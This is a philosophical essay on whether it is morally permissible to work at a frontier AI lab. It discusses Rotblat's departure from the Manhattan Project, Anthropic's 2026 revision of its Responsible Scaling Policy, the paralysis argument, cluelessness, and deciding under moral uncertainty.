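The physicist Joseph Rotblat began work on an atomic bomb in Britain because he feared Hitler would get one first. He thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using such a bomb. In 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed the American bomb. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

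Rotblat's excuse for joining held only for a limited time, and he left when it lapsed. In a 1985 essay he recalled why colleagues with similar misgivings had stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would damage their careers. People at frontier labs have similar motives for finding new reasons to stay once their old ones no longer apply.

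Lab employees will also find it harder to tell when their reason for joining no longer applies. Rotblat was worried about one country, and the Allies could find out what it was doing. A lab has many rivals and can always gain more, so an employee who joins because someone worse might build superintelligence first may always have that reason to stay. She needs to decide beforehand what else would make her leave, such as her managers deciding to carry on despite clear evidence that a model is dangerous.

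Until recently, Anthropic's employees could look to the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that the company cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

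PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system was more flexible than tying oneself to the mast. But Ulysses wanted the inflexibility, because he knew he would want to change his mind when he heard the Sirens.

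In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Williams and Freund are more forgiving in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, because the old promise always had an escape clause. At first the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but the second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that it has not lowered any existing safeguards. However, security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation for the industry, and theft is one way a lab might cause mass death.

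The change makes a safety researcher's job easier to defend in one respect. As long as Anthropic would really have paused without adequate safeguards, her work might have allowed a dangerous model to go ahead. If the company will go ahead anyway, her work only makes the model safer. For the same reason, the work of the people who build the models becomes harder to defend.

Anthropic has also said that it will follow its recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. This is the right kind of promise for a lab that claims to race only because others do. Anthropic now publishes reports every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing, which employees can check. But it had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, so anyone whose defence depends on the policy should reread it regularly.

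Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, has said he would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, and whether the world would take it seriously or just laugh and carry on. That is a sensible question for a consequentialist, but it cannot be the only one for someone who accepts a constraint on imposing risk, because the people she endangers have a complaint even if a pause would achieve nothing.

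Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should leave the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader fairly asked what conditions would make this a good idea, since his post gives none. He says he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake, and that he will try to live so that he can afford to. He accepted his Anthropic shares for the time being, but said he would keep reconsidering whether to give them up. Someone who would lose a fortune by resigning will find it harder to notice that she should, which is one reason Coxon impressed people by leaving before his shares vested.

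### Speaking out and refusing work

Rotblat agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his example could not persuade any of them to follow him. Carlsmith negotiated better terms. He needs Anthropic's approval to write publicly about his own work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He admits that social pressure, confidential information and lack of time may still keep him quiet, and he would treat being kept quiet as a strong reason to leave.

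Freedom to speak matters to more than one of the defences. A researcher who opposes the danger from inside may need to warn people outside, and she cannot correct the impression that she approves of the lab unless she is allowed to say what she thinks. She must also be free to refuse some work. If her excuse is that she makes models safer, it does not cover spending a month making them more capable because another team is short of staff, or signing a safety assessment she does not believe. The lab may well find her less useful as a result, and if it would dismiss her for refusing, she should know that before she joins.

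The critic who compared labs to genocidal parties said that building such systems might be morally murky rather than evil, but the developer would have to announce loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine, ask the public to shut down its whole industry, and lobby seriously for a shutdown. Someone else in the discussion explained this as something like asking for consent. It is at best a distant substitute for consent, since governments may ignore the request for reasons unrelated to what their citizens want, but it would at least give people a chance to refuse.

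No frontier lab has done this, but the employees who signed the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* took a small step towards it. Signing fits well with the claim that one works at a lab only because others would carry on, since a coordinated slowdown would remove that excuse. It is also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, particularly when so many colleagues sign too. If no slowdown comes, each signatory must still decide how long to go on building these systems.

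## Whether the argument tells against the theory or against the job

A researcher who finds none of these defences convincing can either give up the job or decide that the principle condemning it is false. She can't choose between these by logic alone, because a valid argument rules out only accepting all the premises while rejecting the conclusion. People will accept the conclusion or reject a premise depending on whether they are surer of the premises or surer that the conclusion is false.

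### How hard the conclusion is to believe

Suppose the researcher is 90% sure of each of the objection's four premises. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 40%, so she should be at least 60% sure that it is wrong for anyone to work at the lab. If she is only 20% sure of that, she has been too confident about at least one premise, though she still has to work out which.

The less believable a valid argument's conclusion is, the more reason we have to doubt that its premises are all true. Hardly anyone would give even a 1% chance to the paralysis argument's conclusion that we should do as little as possible. Anyone who gives it less than that must also give less than a 1% chance to the argument's premises all being true.

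The conclusion about labs is much easier to believe. Plenty of thoughtful people are undecided about it, and almost everyone could follow it without changing what they do. If frontier labs employed 50,000 people, only one person in 160,000 would be breaking the rule. We are also used to the idea that some occupations, such as killing for hire, are wrong for anybody.

A rule against working at a frontier lab would inconvenience very few people, but so would a rule against playing the oboe, and that doesn't make either rule correct. Still, a defender of the job can't dismiss the rule as absurd, as one can with paralysis, and needs an independent reason to think the work is permissible.

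Nye finds paralysis absurd because we would have to waste away over effects that nobody can predict and that should prevent about as much harm as they cause. He does not think we should dismiss a moral theory just because it demands a great deal, even if it implies that, as things happen to stand, we must all let ourselves die. If each of us carried an infection that would kill hundreds of strangers, we might have to take that possibility seriously. The case against the lab does not rest on unpredictable effects that roughly offset each other. Almost everyone would agree that the chance of killing billions of people counts against building something, even if they think other reasons outweigh it.

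A false theory can have true implications. A theory that forbids nearly everything forbids murder, and murder is still wrong if the theory is false. So the paralysis argument works as a defence of taking a job at Anthropic only if every plausible constraint that forbids the job, and not just an overly broad one, also forbids ordinary acts like going to the shop.

Giving up constraints altogether to justify taking a job would be hard to accept, since it would permit the surgeon to take the healthy patient's organs if nobody finds out. It may also conflict with how we hold each other responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Samuel Scheffler argued in 2004 that we cannot treat one another as responsible agents without some distinction like the one between doing and allowing harm, even though philosophers disagree about where to draw it. If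 he is right, paralysis is a reason to look for a better version of the distinction rather than abandon it.

### The lab and the drive to the shop

A better version of the theory would have to permit driving to the shop for milk. Whether it would also permit working at a frontier lab depends on how similar the two activities are. The drive's effects in 2350 are so unlike the danger it poses to pedestrians today that the two need to be assessed separately.

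| | The drive, distant effects | The drive, today's pedestrians | A frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone describe how people would die? | No | Yes | Yes, in outline |
| Does the evidence point to harm or to benefit? | To neither | To a very small harm | To both, for different reasons |
| Is there an alternative without this danger? | Only doing almost nothing | Often | Yes |
| Expected deaths | Perhaps thousands or millions | About one five-millionth | One million, if the chance of killing everyone is one in 8,000 |
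| Would the victims face as great a risk anyway? | Yes | No | Disputed |

The first difference affects what we mean by causing a death. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a critical essay on MacAskill and Mogensen, points out that the word "cause" is ambiguous. In one sense, an act causes everything that would have gone differently without it. In the sense we normally use, it causes only what it makes more likely. People who say that carbon emissions caused floods in Lisbon mean that emissions made such floods more likely, not just that the weather would otherwise have been different, which is true of any change in history. Your parents' marriage caused your birth in the normal sense, but your mother's schoolteacher did not.

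The driver causes deaths in 2350 only in the first sense, but the lab may cause deaths in the second sense, because its systems can't kill anyone unless it builds them.

The evidence also differs in kind. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Greaves considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. Helping her might lead to an additional murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but for every story in which it does, there is an exactly matching, equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. One should therefore give the two stories the same probability and ignore both. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

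Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons to think one of two acts will have systematically better long-run effects, real reasons to think the other will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. A frontier lab seems to fit this description. It may publish evidence of danger and support regulation, but it may also make its rivals hurry. These effects are not symmetric, so one cannot assume they cancel out. Carlsmith says most action in AI suffers from "sign-uncertainty", meaning that one cannot tell whether its overall effect is good or bad.

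The driver's ignorance therefore excuses her in a way that the lab's does not. She has no reason to think going out endangers anyone more than staying in. A lab has several reasons to think its work is dangerous, and must show that other reasons outweigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If that is right, the driver's excuse may be weaker than it looks, but the lab's is no stronger.

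It is also much easier to avoid working at a lab than to avoid affecting the distant future. An engineer who works at a hospital instead will still delay other drivers on her way there, and so change who is born, but she won't be helping to build something she thinks might kill everyone. A constraint against helping to create foreseeable dangers of this size rules out only a few jobs.

The number of expected deaths does not clearly separate the cases. If a motorist makes 50,000 trips in her life and has a 1% chance of being in a fatal accident, each trip accounts for at most about one five-millionth of a death. It would take 5 trillion trips, or about 600 for every person on Earth, to equal the commenter's million expected deaths. But MacAskill and Mogensen think the distant effects of a single drive may include thousands or even millions of deaths. If we count those, a drive may be as deadly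 as a frontier lab. The figure of a million is therefore alarming only if we have already decided that foreseeable deaths matter in a way that unforeseeable ones do not.

The remaining question is whether the victims would face the same danger anyway. Unruh's exception for acts that raise nobody's risk lets the driver go to the shop, but it covers the lab only if the lab doesn't add to the danger. Unlike the driver, who doesn't have to find out anything, the lab has to know a good deal about its rivals to benefit from the exception.

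The commenter who called the objection "just the paralysis argument" was therefore mistaken. The two arguments look alike because both count the deaths an agent brings about without subtracting the deaths it prevents. But someone can reject the paralysis argument because the driver raises nobody's risk, and still object to a lab that raises people's risk. The other commenter, who found the argument a bit stronger than usual in this case, was closer to the truth. That judgment is if anything too cautious for a lab that increases the danger, though it may be about right for one that decreases it.

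Both arguments also seem to need arithmetic that some non-consequentialists reject. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum argues that non-consequentialists should not handle risk by multiplying probabilities by values. He thinks that when you cannot know whether an act is in your power, your options differ in kind, not just in risk, from those you would have under certainty. Someone holding the Dice of Fortuna cannot choose to save a life, only to do something that may save or kill. Similarly, a lab that doesn't know how to make superintelligence safe cannot choose to build a safe one. A reader of *The Paralysis of Deontology?* made a related complaint, that the argument reads like a consequentialist's attempt to explain how a deontologist would think.

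If Tenenbaum is right, small unforeseeable harms can't be added up to a prohibition, as the paralysis argument requires, and the commenter can't appeal to the million expected deaths. But the objection to the lab can be made without that number, just as we can see that it is wrong to point a revolver at a sleeping man and pull the trigger without calculating the expected harm.

### Customers, chip makers and teachers

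However, paralysis can also return through premise (4), under which it is wrong to take part in a grave wrong, because people outside the lab take part in what it does too. Customers pay for the next model, chip makers supply the hardware, investors provide the capital, and universities train the engineers. These connections are easy to describe, so nobody can dismiss them as unforeseeable.

The contributions aren't always tiny, either. Suppose that one year of a lab's work carries a one in 8,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, which amounts to a million expected deaths, and that the lab earns $20 billion that year. Someone who pays it $20 a month provides 12 billionths of its revenue. That share of the expected deaths is 0.012 of a death, slightly more than the motorist accounts for in a lifetime of driving. Parfit's objection to equal shares still applies, since the lab might raise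 the money elsewhere, but the estimate isn't unreasonable, because each extra dollar lets the lab buy a little more computing power.

The chip maker probably contributes more to frontier AI than any single engineer. Carlsmith owned shares in several public companies linked to AI before he joined Anthropic, and anyone whose pension is invested across the whole stock market also owns such shares. If taking part is enough for guilt, he was guilty before he applied for the job, and the farmers who feed the engineers and the teachers who taught them algebra are guilty too.

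This worry is older than the debate about AI. Nye reports that Scheffler and Laura Cannon thought the far-reaching effects of our economic choices were a problem for common-sense ideas of responsibility. Cannon wondered whether a butterfly that understood chaos theory would sit paralysed on its branch for fear of starting a storm.

The paralysis argument is the best argument for keeping the job and giving up the principle. An ordinary life in a modern economy contributes to many grave wrongs besides the dangers of AI. A principle that forbids every such contribution permits almost nothing, and it is much less believable than the claim that an engineer may work at a lab.

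But this refutes only the claim that taking part to any degree is wrong, not the constraint on imposing risk. The engineer escapes the objection only if she doesn't differ from the algebra teacher in any important way, and there are at least three ways to distinguish them.

One way to draw the line is by how much a person contributes. The reader who distinguished two senses of "cause" observes that we may blame an arms trader but never think of blaming every supply chain that made a murder possible. But philosophers disagree about whether very small contributions count at all. *Re-defining Sustainability* summarizes a dispute about carbon emissions in which Bernward Gesang thinks one person's emissions may be unable to make a morally relevant difference. Julia Nefsky argues that if there is sometimes no precise fact about whether the result is harmful, expected consequences cannot fully explain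 our reasons to avoid contributing to a harm. Nye defends the appeal to expected consequences against both of them.

If Nye is right, the customer's 0.012 of a death is a real reason not to subscribe, but a much weaker one than the engineer's reason not to build the model. Contribution is then a matter of degree. That is enough to avoid paralysis, because a moderate benefit outweighs a weak reason, and a subscriber may gain a good deal from the product. It also means that a chip maker may be more to blame than most of the lab's staff, which seems reasonable.

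*Purpose* separates the two cases more clearly, because the engineer is trying to build the dangerous system, whereas the teacher was trying to teach algebra. But it excuses too many people, since a chip maker may care only about selling chips and an engineer only about her salary. More generally, Nye reports in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* that several authors have argued convincingly against making our moral reasons depend on our own intentions. It is hard to see why the people at risk should care what an engineer hopes to get out of her work.

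One can keep part of the idea by asking what a contribution is for, whatever the contributor wants. If every frontier lab closed tomorrow, algebra would be just as useful, a technique for training larger models would be much less useful, and a data centre designed for one lab's training runs would lose most of its purpose. This test separates the engineer and some suppliers from teachers and farmers.

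*Avoidability* is less helpful by itself. It explains why we don't blame people for using electricity from a grid that also powers a data centre. But cancelling a subscription is easier than changing careers, so by this test the customer would be more to blame than the engineer. Avoidability is better used to decide whether to excuse people who have contributed than to decide who has contributed.

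We can distinguish the engineer from the teacher well enough by the size of their contributions and what those contributions are for. Some cases remain unclear, such as an early investor who holds a small stake, but most moral distinctions have unclear cases. The threat of paralysis, like the case of the cook, is therefore a reason to make premise (4) a matter of degree. It does not excuse people who know they are making a large and specific contribution to something they think might kill everyone.

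### Caring about AI suffering but accepting the risk to people

The objection began as a charge of inconsistency against people who refuse to risk causing AI suffering but work for a company that may kill people. They could answer it by worrying less about AI suffering or more about human deaths.

The numbers alone do not prove an inconsistency. In expectation, the risks of AI suffering that staff supposedly found unacceptable range from at least 10,000 miserable lives (1% of a million) to 50 million (5% of a billion). The commenter's million expected deaths falls between the two, and a life of nothing but misery may be worse than an early death. But an employee who thinks the lab itself has a 1% chance of killing everyone accepts 80 million expected deaths, which is more than the highest figure for AI suffering.

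She might reply that her concern for AI suffering is partly a concern for people. One commenter agreed that we should not generally accept a greater risk of permanent catastrophe to prevent Earth-scale AI suffering, but added that AI systems learn a lot from how they have seen other AI systems treated. If so, treating today's models well may make later ones safer. Someone who cares about AI suffering for this reason isn't applying a constraint.

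She might also think that a lab has special duties to the AI systems it creates, as parents have to their children. A model that could suffer would exist only because of the lab and would depend on it for everything. This is a good reason to take its suffering seriously. But these special duties hardly explain why the lab may risk strangers' lives, since strangers already have a very strong claim not to be killed.

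Saying that rivals would endanger people anyway would not help an employee much, because the same excuse could be made for endangering AI systems. If Anthropic held back a model for fear that it might suffer, its customers could switch to a competitor whose models might suffer just as much. An employee who rejects the excuse in that case cannot rely on it when the victims are human, unless she can point to some difference between the cases.

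The best way to judge the charge of inconsistency is by what the employee does about each risk. If she stays at the lab and urges it to take more care over AI suffering, she is consistent, because she is doing for the models what a safety researcher does for people. The charge applies if she would block a release over a 1% chance of tormenting a million AI systems but allow one with a 1% chance of killing a million people. She could answer it by insisting on holding the model back in both cases, or by explaining why the second risk is easier to justify.

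It is also unclear whether anyone at Anthropic holds this view. The original critic was describing an impression from conversations, and he said his numbers were rough. Carlsmith, at least, does not seem to treat the two dangers differently. As he prepared to join the company, he wrote that the moral status of AI systems and the danger to humanity were major concerns for him, and he took the job with misgivings about both.

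### What consequentialists don't know

A researcher who gives up the constraint to keep the job must still ask whether the job does more good than harm. Greaves explains why this is harder to answer than consequentialists used to think. The effects of the drive to the shop grow with every generation, which makes it a counterexample to J. J. C. Smart's suggestion that the effects of an act usually fade away like ripples on a pond.

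Greaves also uses the mathematics of random walks to reject the idea that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. When each step is equally likely to go up or down, the average distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. If a trip to the shop sets off a million independent events that each save or end one life, the numbers of lives saved and ended will typically differ by about 800 in one direction or the other. A consequentialist can therefore almost never know which of two acts will *in fact* turn out better.

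She can still compare their expected value if she gives matching stories about the future equal probabilities. Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which says that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Applied without restriction, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that a book's cover is all one colour. The probability that it is red is one half if you treat red and not red as equally likely, but one tenth if you treat ten possible colours as equally likely.

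Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. People readily give equal chances to heads and tails when they know nothing about a coin, and doctors rely on similar assumptions when they interpret medical trials. It seems just as safe to give equal chances to the matching stories about the old lady, so a consequentialist can go to the shop without worrying about the effects in 2350.

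Complex cluelessness is more serious. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly based on estimates of how many young children it saves. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and this may matter more than the benefit to the children. There are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and it would be a mistake to give the two sides equal probability just because neither is decisive.

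A researcher with a job offer from a frontier lab is in much the same position. Suppose that on some reasonable estimates her joining would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, and on others would raise it by as much. She could pick the probability that seems best to her. Greaves thinks this may be the right response, but also explores the idea that a rational person would keep the whole range of estimates in mind.

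It is then unclear what the researcher should do. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every estimate. She may therefore take the job or refuse it, and consequentialism doesn't help her choose. On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on *any* estimate, so both taking the job and refusing it are wrong. This is a worse result than that of the paralysis argument, which permits us to sit still.

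Unforeseeable effects may be a greater problem for consequentialists than for non-consequentialists in deciding whether to work at a frontier lab, even if MacAskill and Mogensen are right that the reverse is true of buying milk. Consequentialists need to know what difference the lab makes to the total danger, whereas a constraint on imposing risk applies as soon as the lab's own systems are dangerous enough. Non-consequentialists can't ignore the total, since they too care about outcomes and several of their defences of the job depend on it. But for them, uncertainty about the total weakens the excuse for imposing risk without weakening the case against it.

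### Deciding without knowing which theory is true

Many people will finish these arguments unsure whether there are any constraints. What they should do then depends on how much is at stake on each theory as well as on which theory seems likelier. Someone who is 51% sure that an act is harmless and 49% sure that it is a terrible wrong should probably not do it.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness, a method that takes account of this. For each option, you score how strongly each theory favours it, multiply each score by your confidence in the theory, and add up the results. Suppose a researcher scores three options from 0 to 10. The scores are invented and assume that safety work at the lab does slightly more good than safety work elsewhere.

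| | Consequentialism | A theory with constraints | If equally confident in both | If 80% confident in consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable at the lab | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Safety research at the lab | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8.8 |
| Safety research elsewhere | 7 | 10 | 8.5 | 7.6 |

She should do safety research at the lab if she is more than two thirds confident in consequentialism, and otherwise do it elsewhere. Making models more capable ranks last however confident she is. An engineer who thinks faster progress at this lab would make the world safer would give that work a higher consequentialist score, and might get a different answer.

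One well-known difficulty with the method is that many theories permit us to do less than the best. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five strangers, and you can stop it only by putting your legs in its path. Most people think doing so would be admirable but not required. A method that always selects the highest-scoring option has no obvious way to treat the best act as optional. Similarly, a theory with constraints might permit the researcher to become a gardener instead, even if safety research scores higher on that theory.

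It is also unclear how to put different theories on one scale, and this can bring back paralysis. Suppose you give only a 1% chance to the theory behind the paralysis argument, on which harms count twice as much as benefits. If your trip to buy milk sets off a million even gambles, it scores −500,000 on that theory. Multiplied by 1%, this is still −5,000, which far outweighs the value of the milk, so you would have to stay at home even though you are 99% sure the theory is false.

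Giving every theory the same range of scores, as the table does, prevents this. On a scale from 0 to 10, the theory you hardly believe can add at most 0.1 points to the case for staying in. But then buying the right milk gets the same 10 points on one theory as saving humanity on another, which cannot be right in general. Nobody has a fully satisfactory solution, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact totals.

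It is safer to look for options that do well on more than one theory. *The Paralysis Argument* ends by suggesting that consequentialists and non-consequentialists may both be driven to devote their lives to improving the long-run future. Whether or not that argument succeeds, AI safety research outside the labs is attractive to both. Carlsmith advises safety researchers to think hard about whether they would be more useful at Anthropic than at non-profits, governments or other companies. If the difference is small, a researcher who gives any real weight to constraints has good reason to prefer a non-profit or a government.
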